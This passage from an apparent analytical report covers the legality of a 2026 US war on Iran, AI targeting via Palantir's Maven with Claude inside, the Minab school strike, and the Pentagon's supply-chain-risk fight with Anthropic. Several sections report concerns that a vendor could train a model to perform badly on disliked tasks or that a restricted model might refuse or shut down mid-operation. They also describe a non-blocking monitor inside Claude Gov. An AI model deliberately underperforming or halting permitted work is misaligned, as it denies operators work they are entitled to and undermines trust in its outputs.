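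Trump notified Congress on 2 March in a letter quoted by Fox News, relying on his constitutional authority as commander in chief. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, has a two-part test for such cases. According to speakers at a Brookings event, it asks whether the operation serves an important enough national interest, and whether its expected "nature, scope, and duration" amount to war in the constitutional sense.

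The second part is difficult to satisfy here. Trump called the campaign "massive and ongoing", and it was meant to destroy Iran's navy and missile industry. In *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, Anderson (2026) concluded three days into the war that the attack pushed even the executive branch's generous view of presidential power to its limits.

Congress voted several times on whether to stop the war before the union vote, and refused each time. The Senate rejected a war powers resolution by 47 to 53 on 4 March, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026). The House rejected another by 212 to 219 the next day, according to Michigan Public's *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran* (2026). Both chambers refused again in mid-April. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *House narrowly rejects resolution directing Trump to end 'hostilities'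 in Iran* (2026) reported that the House did so by a single vote, 213 to 214. The House voted on 16 April, the day The Information reported Google's negotiations with the Pentagon.

Congress never authorised the war. Defenders of the war could fairly say that elected representatives had considered it four times and let it continue, but declining to forbid a war is different from authorising one.

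The 60 days ran out on Friday 1 May, the day the Pentagon announced its agreements with Google and the other AI suppliers. Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities had "terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April. NOTUS pointed out that American forces remained in the region and that the naval blockade continued. In a June letter released by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), senators disputed Trump's reading and asked him to publish the Justice Department opinion behind it.

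Congress then reversed its position, with little effect. The House passed a resolution against the war on 3 June, as Jacobson (2026) reported for PolitiFact, and the Senate approved it by 50 to 48 on 23 June, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026). No such resolution had passed both chambers before. Its legal force was doubtful, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor (2026), because the 1973 law does not send these resolutions to the president for signature, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such measures must go to the president to have legal effect. The White House also considers the 1973 law unconstitutional. In July the House passed a second resolution by 214 to 208, and a similar measure failed in the Senate by 47 to 49, according to Michigan Public's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution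 to end the war* (2026).

**International law.** The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments, including the US government, also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. McBrien (2026) reported in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* that on 10 March the United States told the Security Council it was defending both itself and Israel.

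Rubinstein gave the full argument in his memo of 21 April. He wrote that Iran had attacked Americans and Israelis for years, through its own forces and the armed groups it supports, and had fired missiles and drones directly at Israel in April and October 2024. He concluded that an armed conflict existed by June 2025 at the latest, when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a short war between Israel and Iran. In his view, the ceasefire that followed did not end the conflict, because the parties reached no settlement and kept preparing to fight. He argued that a state in an ongoing conflict does not have to show again that an attack is imminent or that force is necessary.

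A rebuttal in Just Security disputed nearly every step of Rubinstein's argument. Trump had declared an "Official END" to the 2025 war, and the State Department had listed it that October among eight wars he had ended. Iran's two barrages against Israel had each followed Israeli attacks. According to the rebuttal, Rubinstein also confused the rules on when the Geneva Conventions apply with the rules on when a state may resort to force. Russia and Ukraine, for example, were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, but that did not make Russia's full invasion lawful.

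Some lawyers were less sure of the critics' case. Another essay on Just Security argued that the critics were sometimes more certain than the complex facts allowed, and that the fighting with Iran differed fundamentally from the administration's operations in Venezuela and against suspected drug boats. This caution is reasonable, since Iran had fired missiles at an American ally. That makes the war easier to defend than the other operations, but it does not show that the war was legal.

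Judging by the published arguments, the critics have the better case. Rubinstein cited a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, who said that a state need not prove imminence again once it has lawfully resorted to force against an armed group. His theory therefore depends on the initial resort to force being lawful, which the critics dispute. Rubinstein also named no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025.

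The memo also fits awkwardly with Trump's letter to Congress ten days later. Rubinstein held that the 2025 conflict had continued despite a ceasefire and ongoing negotiations, while Trump held that the same conditions had ended the hostilities of 2026. A lawyer can defend both positions, because one concerns international law and the other an American statute, but each time the administration chose the reading that left the president free to act. This is the closest thing to caprice in the legal record. However, the members had most likely voted before Trump sent his letter, and few people had noticed the memo. According to ThePrint, the State Department posted it online but, unusually, did not send it to the press.

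### The case for the war

Supporters of the war had a serious argument that the United States was responding to decades of violence, and that Trump was finally acting on a long-standing policy rather than on a whim. Rubinstein's memo lists the 1983 Beirut bombing that killed 241 American service members, roadside bombs that killed at least 600 Americans in Iraq, and well over 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities between 2021 and 2024. Trump also said the regime had recently killed tens of thousands of its own citizens as they protested.

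The most persuasive argument concerns nuclear weapons. States develop them in secret, and a government that waits for proof of an imminent attack may wait too long. Rubinstein argued that the last effective moment for self-defence would come before Iran had a weapon and the means to deliver it. The case for acting early is strong if one believes that Iran was trying to build a bomb and that negotiations could not stop it.

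Both beliefs are open to dispute. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons, and Trump had said the strikes of June 2025 "obliterated" its programme. A 2015 agreement had placed tight, verified limits on that programme until Trump withdrew in 2018, as Just Security's rebuttal noted.

In *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished*, the Department of War claimed that American forces had helped accomplish all of the president's goals in less than 40 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the US command for the Middle East, said on 31 March that Iran's ships were not sailing and its aircraft were not flying. The military damage was evidently heavy, but Iran was still claiming attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in December, so the victory announced in April was at best incomplete.

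### AI in the bombing campaign

The main AI system known to have been used against Iran is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, the programme that Google left after its employees protested. The system combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence so that staff can find possible targets, rank them and match them with weapons. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible without it.

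Anthropic's Claude was part of that system. A Washington Post report, reprinted by The News International, said that Maven with Claude inside it provided "real-time targeting and target prioritisation", according to three people familiar with it. The Pentagon was by then trying to remove Anthropic's products in a dispute over the company's usage limits. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stressed that Claude was one component of a much larger system. Much of the coverage blurred this distinction, so readers could easily have concluded that a chatbot was choosing the targets.

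Military officials described a more limited role for AI. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said in an article carried by Jewish World Review that AI helped with the first screening of incoming data, leaving human analysts free to verify it. According to RTÉ, Cooper said that people would always make the final decision to fire, but also that AI could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds".

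Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said that the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the researcher Steven Feldstein put the number of strikes with AI assistance at more than 13,000. But "assistance" could mean anything from sorting photographs to recommending a target, so the figure is a poor measure of how much officers depended on the software. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) described the extent of AI's use as unclear, and the later accounts have not settled the question.

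None of these accounts names Gemini or any other Google model. Google signed its classified agreement almost three weeks after the heavy bombing stopped, so the Pentagon cannot have used Gemini under that agreement in the March campaign, though it could have done so in the strikes from May onwards. Middle East Eye reported that DeepMind staff had voted over concerns that the United States was using their technology to wage war on Iran. They had reason to fear such use in the future, but no public evidence shows that it had already happened.

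### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike was the deadliest reported in the war. Klare put the death toll at more than 170, most of them pupils.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that, according to a preliminary military investigation, American forces had hit the school while attacking a neighbouring Iranian base. This contradicted Trump's suggestion that Iran might be to blame. The school building had once belonged to the base, and officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Reuters (2026) confirmed the use of old intelligence but reported that it was unclear how this had happened or whether anything else had contributed.

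These findings attribute the mistake to outdated information and do not establish that AI selected the school. AI could still have contributed, because Maven shows users intelligence from many databases, and an old entry could look as reliable as a new one. A high rate of strikes may also leave less time for checking. A thousand targets in a day averages one every minute and a half, but that figure does not measure how long anyone spent on each, because planners can prepare and review targets for months before a war. It remains unknown whether AI made the mistake at Minab more likely.

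The human failures are better documented. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarised CNN's reporting that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old target information. CNN's three sources said this had contributed directly to the strike.

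The Pentagon had still not released its findings by early July, more than 120 days after the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Amnesty International USA said Trump and Hegseth had slashed the department's programmes for reducing civilian harm the year before.

### The Pentagon as a customer

If the war was capricious because Trump started it during negotiations, changed his justification or bypassed Congress, the White House deserves most of the blame, because the president decided to fight. It would be far more alarming if the Pentagon's generals chose which wars to fight.

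That defence has limits, because the Pentagon's civilian leadership belongs to the administration and Hegseth publicly argued for the war from its first week. Seven of the 32 statements on the White House's list are his. Google would also be supplying any war the president ordered. The decision to attack is therefore good evidence of how the Pentagon might use Google's technology, but weaker evidence of the department's own reliability.

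The school in Minab is better evidence about the Pentagon, which was responsible for the database, the coordinates, the decision whether to check them and the investigation afterwards. The president's motives do not explain any of these. The main facts were public by 11 March, well before the union vote. The worker could have made a stronger case by citing the school than by using the word "capricious", but is not reported to have mentioned it.

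One terrible error among thousands of strikes does not prove that an armed force is reckless, since every large air campaign has killed civilians by mistake. The warnings and the long silence are more damaging, because they suggest that the Pentagon could have prevented the error and was slow to account for it. Voters in April did not know about the warnings, which became public in July, and six or seven weeks without a final report was not yet unusual. What they knew justified doubts about how carefully the Pentagon chose its targets, but did not yet show that it ignored its own safeguards.

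### What the word "lawful" restrains

The war supports a better argument against Google's deal, one that does not depend on knowing the president's intentions. The value of the "any lawful use" clause depends on who interprets the law and who can correct a wrong interpretation. The executive branch's own lawyers approved a large war against Iran without a vote of Congress, on grounds that many specialists rejected, and nobody outside the executive branch was able to overrule them.

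Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor who once ran the Office of Legal Counsel, called the office's opinions on the use of force "famously promiscuously permissive" in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*. He observed that courts have never set limits in this area. That leaves Congress and the public to set them, and they rarely intervene before something has gone badly wrong. This fits what happened in June, when both chambers voted to end the war and it went on. Even the test Rubinstein used to decide whether a conflict had ended came partly from a manual the Pentagon writes.

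The main reply is that the law on starting a war is separate from the law on fighting one. An officer who asks Gemini to rank targets must follow the rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians and taking precautions to limit civilian harm, whether or not the war itself is legal. The United States has many military lawyers who work on these rules every day. A doubtful legal opinion about the president's war powers does not show that these lawyers will approve unlawful strikes.

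The reply is sound but incomplete, and it makes the war weaker evidence about targeting than critics might like. It also means Gemini could help plan every strike in an illegal war without any single request breaching the laws of war. The rules on targeting have the same weakness in enforcement. The Pentagon ran its own investigation into the Minab strike and withheld the results for months, even though journalists and human rights groups already knew about the strike. A supplier whose model was used on a classified network would know less than those journalists and groups did.

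This argument is more an objection to the contract than to the present Pentagon. Administrations of both parties have used the Office of Legal Counsel's two-part test, and earlier presidents ordered strikes in Kosovo and Syria on legal grounds that many scholars doubted. A clause that relies on the government's own view of the law would have been a weak restraint under any of them. Someone who thinks the war with Iran was justified could still accept this argument and want Google to insist on specific prohibitions.

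## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic insisted on terms that barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon cut the company off for keeping them. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on most of the facts she relied on.

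### Claude's military use before the dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic said in a public reply to Hegseth that it had supported the military since June of that year. In an earlier ruling, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin dated the start to November, through a partnership with Palantir. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security users. The Pentagon's vetting agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review.

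Anthropic's terms were looser for military customers than for the public. By January 2026 military customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but their terms had always excluded autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

These exclusions existed only in the contract. According to Lin's order, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. A monitor inside Claude Gov scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it or switch it off. It could only offer a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested before approving.

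If an agency had used Claude to search Americans' phone records in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the news. Claude's training might have led it to refuse some of the requests, but the contract relied on the Pentagon to comply. The exclusions therefore protected Americans less than Anthropic's admirers may have assumed, and they gave Anthropic less power over military operations than Pentagon officials claimed.

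### The negotiation and the deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From early December, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording. Lin later called their tone consistently respectful.

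Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous warfare, but the objection to surveillance would remain until the law changed. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

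On 9 January Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

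Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The threats are more consistent if the Pentagon thought only the restrictions were dangerous, but in that case Hegseth was using a national security label to win an argument over a contract term.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. In a social media post the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth posted a little over an hour later, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or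 partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

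The Pentagon was giving up a system it used heavily when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* cited a Bloomberg report that Claude was then the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

### What the designation is for

The laws on supply chain risk mainly target hidden sabotage. A company that makes chips or software for a weapons system could plant code that leaks secrets or disables the system, and the buyer might not find it in time. Congress therefore let the Pentagon exclude such a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Hegseth relied on two of these laws.

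| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Similar acts, but the list also includes "manipulate" |
| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that can review it |
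| Latest known ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

A designation under either law is much narrower than the ban Hegseth announced. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, would have to stop using Claude in software it wrote for the Air Force but could keep using it to design airliners. Hegseth's post would have forbidden the second use too, and the government later conceded in court that no statute supported that part of his order.

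The effects spread well beyond the military. The Treasury and the agency that regulates housing finance dropped Claude because of Trump's order, and the nuclear regulator refused a request to use it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and would cut its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The government replied that the company's revenue and valuation had kept growing, but the growth came after Lin had suspended most of the measures.

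Applying the label to Anthropic was contested from the start. CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row* reported that no American company had ever publicly received it before. An analysis in Just Security found no public record of the Pentagon using section 3252 against anyone. Another Just Security article found only one earlier public designation under any of these laws, against a Swiss company with alleged Russian ties.

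Critics also pointed out that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, whereas a saboteur hides what it is doing. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the announcement "political theater" on 2 March. Its prediction that the designation would not survive legal challenge turned out to be half right.

### The case for the Pentagon

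The Pentagon's strongest argument is that decisions about war and surveillance should be made by the president and Congress, whom voters can remove, rather than by Amodei, whom nobody elected. If each supplier could add its own rules, what a unit was allowed to do would depend on which company had made its software, and could change whenever that company got a new owner or changed its policy. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

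A supplier's limits could also cause trouble in an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. An officer whose base is under drone attack cannot wait for a software company's approval. Allowing exceptions was a concession compared with an absolute ban, but a private company would still have been deciding during a battle whether to grant them. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations.

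Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that, according to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the incident raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the ethics of the operation or about whether Claude could do the job.

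The technical argument is better than the early claims about a remote switch. Nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned, and its maker shapes its behaviour with each new version. A company with strong moral views could train the next Claude to perform badly on tasks the company disliked, and testing might miss the change. The Pentagon could refuse to install the new version, but its software would then become outdated.

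However, the same risk exists with every AI supplier. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it had lost trust in Anthropic. Loss of trust is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, defended Hegseth by arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but objected to the further penalties.

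### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's supporters argue that sellers are ordinarily free to set terms, that the maker of a product often knows best where it fails, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The Pentagon had used Claude under these two limits since 2024 without identifying a security problem. In his public statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

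Commanding the armed forces does not give elected officials a general right to any product on any terms, which answers part of the argument from democracy. Congress has passed laws that let the government compel production in some circumstances, and Hegseth raised the possibility of using one. Instead, he labeled Anthropic a security risk and tried to cut it off from customers who had nothing to do with the armed forces.

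The word "feud" is still fair, because Anthropic fought back. In an internal memo of 27 February that The Information later published, Amodei called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about their new deal "straight up lies" and suggested that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The memo does not account for the designation, though, because it became public on 4 March, a day after Hegseth had signed it, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had known of the memo earlier.

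### The San Francisco case

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each law. Google and OpenAI staff had written an open letter in February supporting its position. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and other employees of the two companies then signed an amicus brief in a personal capacity. Such briefs let outsiders give a court their views. Lin quoted a brief from 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned that the government's actions would "chill" debate among the people who best understood how AI could go wrong.

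Dean's signature, though not binding on Google, showed that worry about the Pentagon's conduct had reached the company's senior ranks seven weeks before Google accepted terms much like those Anthropic had refused. The employees also had a professional interest in the outcome, because a government that could punish one laboratory for discussing the limits of its models could also punish theirs.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott. She reasoned that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". She wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that the wider measures appeared "designed to punish Anthropic". Her order left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

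Lin went further in her final ruling of 27 August, holding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for protected speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She also found that openly insisting on contract terms did not make a company an adversary likely to sabotage a system. Anthropic lost one major claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

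Several facts in Lin's order weaken the government's explanation. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. The law required Hegseth's letters to Congress to discuss less drastic options, but they did not. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and the government eventually stopped defending the original claim. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

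It is hard to tell whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its demand or for criticising it publicly. Amodei did both in the same statement, so the timing fits either explanation. Lin relied on the language of the posts and on Michael's memo, in which he complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. This is strong evidence that the publicity made the penalty worse, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would have escaped any penalty if it had refused in private.

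### The Washington case

The other lawsuit went to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The three judges were Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by the first President Bush, and two Trump appointees, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. They wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", but they did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during a war.

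Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called this a "resounding victory". National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* disagreed, and described the designation as "plain old bullying". Supporters of the designation could dismiss complaints from the technology industry more easily than criticism from a conservative magazine. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it in other projects. This was still the case when Google signed its own deal on 27 April.

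The same judges upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to stop it performing a function. He reasoned that because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would fail at tasks it considered essential. Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the danger that a heavily restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

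Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He held that the lack of advance notice did no harm because Anthropic was later able to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

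Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", so Congress meant deliberate, deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to give Hegseth what he wanted or risk the same label.

The two courts applied laws that define the risk differently, so their readings of the statutes did not directly conflict. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts did disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Henderson's reading of the 2018 law seems better suited to its purpose, since almost any software company "manipulates" its product by updating it. But the majority's reading has some support in that law's text, which covers "any person", while the older law requires an adversary.

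On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, neither a decision on the request nor a settlement had been reported. Anthropic was therefore still barred from Pentagon work, despite winning in San Francisco.

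### The order to block new models

Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at DeepMind, has said that the government later forced Anthropic to disable access to new models. This appears to be correct, though the evidence is thin. *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, reported that on 21 June the government used its export-control powers to make Anthropic block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The article called the action rushed and legally doubtful, partly because the government was using an export law to stop Americans from using an American model at home.

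The episode was separate from the designation. It involved different legal powers and took place about two months after the union vote. Nobody has shown that it was a reprisal for Anthropic's refusal in February, and alarm about what the new models could do would explain it at least as well. In August, Lin discussed the government's dealings with Anthropic over Mythos at some length but did not mention the block.

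Those dealings had been friendly in the spring. On 7 April Anthropic announced a plan to use Mythos to defend computer systems against attack, and on 17 April Amodei held what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with White House officials. Journalists reported at about that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using the model. DeepMind employees who voted in late April could therefore have seen signs that the feud was easing. These signs also made it harder to believe that the government had ever considered Anthropic a saboteur.

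### What another supplier could learn

The dispute might show that the Pentagon punishes companies that refuse its terms, or only that it wants the same terms from everyone. The second explanation has support, because Hegseth's January order covered all AI contracts and the Pentagon was seeking similar terms from Anthropic's rivals. A large organisation also has good reason to want one rule for all its software.

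Lawfare reported that xAI quickly agreed to supply its model without restrictions, while OpenAI's contract included some limits. So the Pentagon seems to have accepted different wording as long as the supplier could not forbid lawful uses.

The Pentagon's wish for uniform terms explains why it stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told defence contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic, or why Trump's order extended to the housing finance agency. An essay in Just Security drew this distinction, arguing that courts should defer to the government's choice of tools but not to a legal sanction that goes beyond the stated risk. By that test, the Pentagon both insisted on its terms and punished Anthropic for not accepting them.

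Google could still have thought its own position was safer than Anthropic's. Anthropic already had a model inside classified systems, where a sudden restriction could disrupt operations, and it had argued its case in public. Google had no model in those systems, and its quiet withdrawal from the drone contest in February had brought no known penalty. If Lin is right that publicity provoked the government, a supplier that refused discreetly might avoid punishment.

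The government's lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without making any public statement. Katsas then accepted refusal of an essential term as a sufficient reason for the designation. This explanation puts the Pentagon's motives in a better light, but it is worse for other suppliers because it makes any refusal risky, however polite. Google could not have known about the September ruling when it signed, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

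Before 2026, a company that turned down a military contract mainly lost that contract, as Google did when it gave up Project Maven. After February 2026, it also had to consider losing other government customers and the business of contractors that wanted to keep working with the Pentagon. As a rough calculation, if the penalty cost $2 billion, the low end of Anthropic's "multiple billions", a one-in-ten chance of it would be an expected loss of $200 million. Google's original 2025 contract was worth at most the same amount.

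Google has far more business to lose than Anthropic, but would be much harder to punish. An order forbidding every defence contractor to deal with Google would disrupt many of them, so officials might hesitate to give it. By late April Lin had also suspended the boycott and the government-wide ban, which left exclusion from Pentagon work as the main penalty in force. Trade associations were still worried enough to support Anthropic in the Washington case. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed on 22 April, warned about the harm to other suppliers and the burden of compliance.

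No published evidence shows that Google signed because it feared the same treatment. Its managers already wanted more national security work before the dispute became public. But the designation weakened Google's bargaining position even if nobody at the Pentagon mentioned it, because any supplier asking for firmer limits on surveillance knew that the last company to hold out had been called a threat to national security.

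The worker who mentioned the feud had good evidence for it in April. The ultimatum, the posts, the designation and Lin's first ruling were public before Google signed, although the appeals court had since left one designation in force. The Pentagon was also more clearly responsible for its treatment of Anthropic than for the decision to attack Iran. Trump ordered the government-wide ban, but Hegseth set the deadline, signed the designation and announced a boycott that his own lawyers later could not defend. The Pentagon's treatment of its previous supplier was directly relevant to Google, which was about to become one.

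## The dropped weapons pledge and the contract with Israel

DeepMind staff began organising before the Pentagon deal, the Iran war or the Anthropic dispute. One employee told WIRED that the union drive started in February 2025, when Alphabet removed the weapons pledge from Google's AI principles. The Pentagon and Anthropic started discussing terms for GenAI.mil that autumn, and the United States attacked Iran a year after Alphabet removed the pledge. Some DeepMind staff had been objecting to Google's military contracts since at least 2024, when the war in Gaza drew attention to the company's work for Israel.

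### The promise of 2014 and the principles of 2018

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a promise that Google would keep their technology out of military and surveillance work, according to TIME. They also hoped an independent ethics board would govern how the technology was used. The board met only once, and Google's company-wide AI principles later replaced it.

DeepMind gradually lost the independence that had made the promise credible. Its leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI team. Google's cloud business began including DeepMind's technology in the software it sold to governments and armed forces. One employee told TIME in April 2024 that DeepMind might have disliked military work in the past, but "this isn't really our decision any more".

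Google's AI principles came out of the protest against Project Maven, for which the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage. Employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018. Dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018), although Nolan wrote in 2026 that "several" had. Google published the principles on 7 June, with a list of applications it would not pursue.

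### What Google removed in February 2025

The list had four items and was still online on 30 January 2025, according to Tiku and De Vynck's Washington Post article *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google took it down on 4 February. The table compares the items, as they appeared on Google's principles page in 2024, with *Responsible AI*, the company's announcement of the change.

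| What Google had said it would not design or deploy | What the 2025 announcement offers on the same subject |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause "overall harm"; where the risk was material, Google would proceed only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | An assessment of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, for all specific work |
| Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate injury" | Nothing specific |
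| "Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Nothing specific |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | A commitment to "stay consistent with" those principles |

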